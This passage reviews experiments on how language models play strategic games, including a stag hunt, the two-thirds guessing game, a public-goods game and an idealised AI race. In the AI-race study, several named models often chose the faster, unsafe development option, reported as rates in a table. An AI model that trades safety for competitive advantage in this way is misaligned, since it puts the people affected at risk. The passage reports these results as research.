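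The models may have cooperated more than rival developers would, for two reasons. First, if each player chooses independently, hunting the stag is worthwhile when every other player is at least about 39% likely to do so, a much lower threshold than 2/3. Second, the instructions told each model to help the group coordinate on the best equilibrium, whereas a developer's agent might have instructions to protect only its own company.

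The study is the closest of these experiments to the electronic mail game, but it doesn't test common knowledge either. The players didn't know that reports could be false, so they had no reason to ask whether the others had received the same information. Because the software reversed the actions as well as the reports, the experiment also can't isolate the effect of misleading messages. Liu and colleagues say that a future study should falsify the reports without changing the actions.

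### How many steps do language models reason?

If language models take only a few steps of reasoning about each other, as most people do, arguments that need many orders of belief may not predict their behaviour. Teo (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*.

In one game, players pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. In a large group, a rational player never picks a number above 66.7, since two-thirds of the average can't be higher than that. A player who also believes that the others are rational never picks a number above 44.4. If the players' rationality is common knowledge, everyone picks 0.

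People's first guesses average about 37. Larger models generally guessed lower than smaller ones, but the largest picked 44.4 almost every time. That guess is consistent with one order of belief in the others' rationality, but it doesn't show that the model reasoned this way. As with people, it also doesn't show whether the model couldn't reason further or expected the others to stop there.

In the other game, four players repeatedly decided how many of their 20 tokens to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot returned 0.4 to every player, so a player always earned less by contributing a token than by keeping it. Over ten rounds, people's contributions fell by an average of 0.91 tokens a round, whereas the models' average contributions rose slightly at every size.

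If selfish players had common knowledge that they were all rational and which round was last, they would contribute nothing in any round. Nobody would contribute in the last round, because there would be no future cooperation to encourage. The same would then be true of the round before, and so on back to the first. The largest model usually contributed its normal amount even when Teo told it which round was last. But a selfish player needs only to be rational to contribute nothing in the last round, whatever it believes about the others, so the result doesn't show how many orders of belief the model has.

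Teo concludes that each model recalls a fixed response to a type of game rather than working out a strategy as the game unfolds. This may not apply to newer models, because Teo cites a study in which more capable models did stop cooperating in the last round.

### Language models in an AI race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play an idealised AI race that other researchers had already tested on people. In each round, two companies choose between safe development and unsafe development, which is faster and earns more immediately. The company that is ahead at the end wins a large prize, but it may lose everything, and the risk rises with the share of rounds in which it chose unsafe development. Each model played against itself.

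| Players | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash and Flash-Lite models | 73–83% |

Even models with similar averages could respond differently to the same events. The opponent's previous choice was the best predictor of unsafe development for Claude Sonnet 5, as for people, but for GPT-5-nano the best predictor was how far ahead or behind the company was. A modeller therefore can't assume that all AI agents will respond to a rival's behaviour in the same way.

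The experiment measures how safely models play and doesn't test what they know about each other. Pham and colleagues also tested whether one smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17%.

The models in the table may be much better at this. But if an agent can't work out what the rules imply, it lacks the logical omniscience that standard game-theoretic models assume of each player. It could then act differently from the game-theoretic prediction even if it knew everything about its rival's commitments.
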